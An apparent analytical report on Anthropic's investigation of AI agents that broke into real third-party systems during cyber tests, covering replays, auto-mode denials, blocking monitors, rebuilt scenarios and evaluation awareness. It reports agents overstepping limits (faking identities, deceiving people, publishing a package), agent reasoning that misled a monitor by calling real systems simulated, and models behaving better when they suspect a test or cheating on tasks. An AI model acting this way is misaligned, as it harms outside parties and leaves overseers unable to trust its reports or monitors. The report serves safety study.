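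Anthropic ran a limited number of replays from the points where auto mode would have denied an action. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again, but Anthropic did not run enough tests to say how often it would eventually get an action past auto mode. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The internal research model rarely resumed its attack after a denial, so even a 7% denial rate might have prevented some of the harm. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being denied, the model would have had a 97% chance of at least one denial in any 50 actions. However, the denials may have clustered late in the run, after the harm was done.

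The cyberattack filters would certainly have prevented the incidents, but only by blocking the tests themselves. They trigger on the instructions for the exercise, within the first 7,000 tokens and long before any agent reaches the internet. Anthropic therefore leaves them off in cyber tests, and nobody running such a test would have turned them on.

The monitor that Anthropic built after the July disclosure is a more realistic alternative. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it watches for agents that probe their test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But a monitor built in response to an incident should catch that incident, so its record on new ones will be more informative.

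The offline monitor's result for the internal research model is weaker than it looks, because the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the agent had not noticed the harm and written about it. Noticing the harm is also why the agent stopped. In most replays the agent did not stop, and the monitor might well have missed the attack in those. For Mythos 5, the agent's reasoning misled the monitor by describing everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

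A simpler safeguard was also missing, since none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic added a reminder of these limits to Mythos 5's transcript, near its harmful actions. The agent stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Opus 4.7 touched the company's system in about 69% of replays. This fell to 23% when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firm note from the operator. An operator should therefore write the limits into the instructions, but shouldn't assume that an agent will still follow them a thousand actions later.

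### Rebuilding the scenario from the start

A replay that begins in the middle of a run gives the agent a history of misconduct, which it may simply continue. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises from scratch, in which the agent could succeed only by going outside the permitted limits. It counted a run as severely harmful if the agent took at least one action such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Of 150 Mythos 5 runs, 82% were severely harmful, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

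The rebuilt exercise suggests that Mythos 5's incident was not a fluke. It was lucky that so little damage followed, as apparently only security firms installed the package before the registry removed it. Neither newer model is safe enough to run without outside controls.

These rates do not predict how often such harm would occur in ordinary use. An AI auditor ran the exercises and adapted them to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use meet impossible tasks with unclear limits.

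The models' rankings also vary with the method. When Anthropic gave nine models the original transcripts up to just before a harmful step, Opus 5 always held back on Mythos 5's transcript but almost never on the internal research model's. At action 1,238, Opus 5 never backed off within ten actions, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 14% of the time. In July, Anthropic tentatively suggested that more advanced models respond more appropriately. Mythos 5.1's results fit that suggestion much better than Opus 5's do.

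### What the agents said they believed

In July, Anthropic based its account of the incidents on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had described real systems as part of a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they believed this and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By the end of August, it also blamed the agents' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

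Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's reading came from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result the agent had received, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the agent had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could apparently recognise the evidence but failed to do so during the task.

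Anthropic then used replays to test whether the agent's stated belief affected its actions. At action 67, just before the agent committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that they might be from about 11% to 88%. In either case, it took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

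The internal research model was different, because changing its stated reasoning about whether the situation was real moved its stopping rate from 0% to 100%. Both transcripts contain similar talk of simulations, but it seems to have influenced one agent's behavior much more than the other's. Anthropic could learn this only by experiment. Such experiments can help explain why an agent stopped as well as why it attacked. If an agent writes that it is stopping to avoid harm, investigators can replay the incident without that thought to test whether it contributed to the decision.

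### Independent checks and models that recognise a test

Anthropic built the models, chose the points to replay and designed the measures. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic's researchers could not check them all. Anthropic considers comparisons between conditions more reliable than single rates, so the contrast between 0% and 100% deserves more confidence than the exact figure of 5.5%. In its favour, the assessment made Anthropic's models look worse than the July account had, and Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

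Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR access to staff and transcripts, including some transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents. An outside reviewer could usefully count the runs in which an agent reached the internet but stopped before doing harm. Anthropic searched for incidents and gives no such count, so nobody can say how unusual it was among real runs for the internal research model to stop.

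A harder problem, which independence would not solve, is that models may recognise a reconstruction as a test, and this can bias the results in either direction. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, the agent had correctly reasoned that the situation was in some way fake. An agent that would hold back from attacking a real company might attack one it had correctly identified as fake. But an agent that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule this out as the reason for the newer Anthropic models' better conduct, since Mythos 5 had raised the suspicion in only 2% of their simulated challenges.

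The problem seems to be growing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A blog post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cites Anthropic's own audits, in which awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, the two newer models in the rebuilt exercise, and in 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

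The blogger peralice (2026) ran a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a single kind of task, but they suggest that a re-run with an older model may resemble the real incident more closely than a re-run with its successor.

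Starting from a real transcript should help, because most of what the agent reads actually happened, but the results of any new commands are still invented. When Järviniemi and colleagues re-ran the AISI incident from edited summaries of the real transcript, they left out their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its behaviour.
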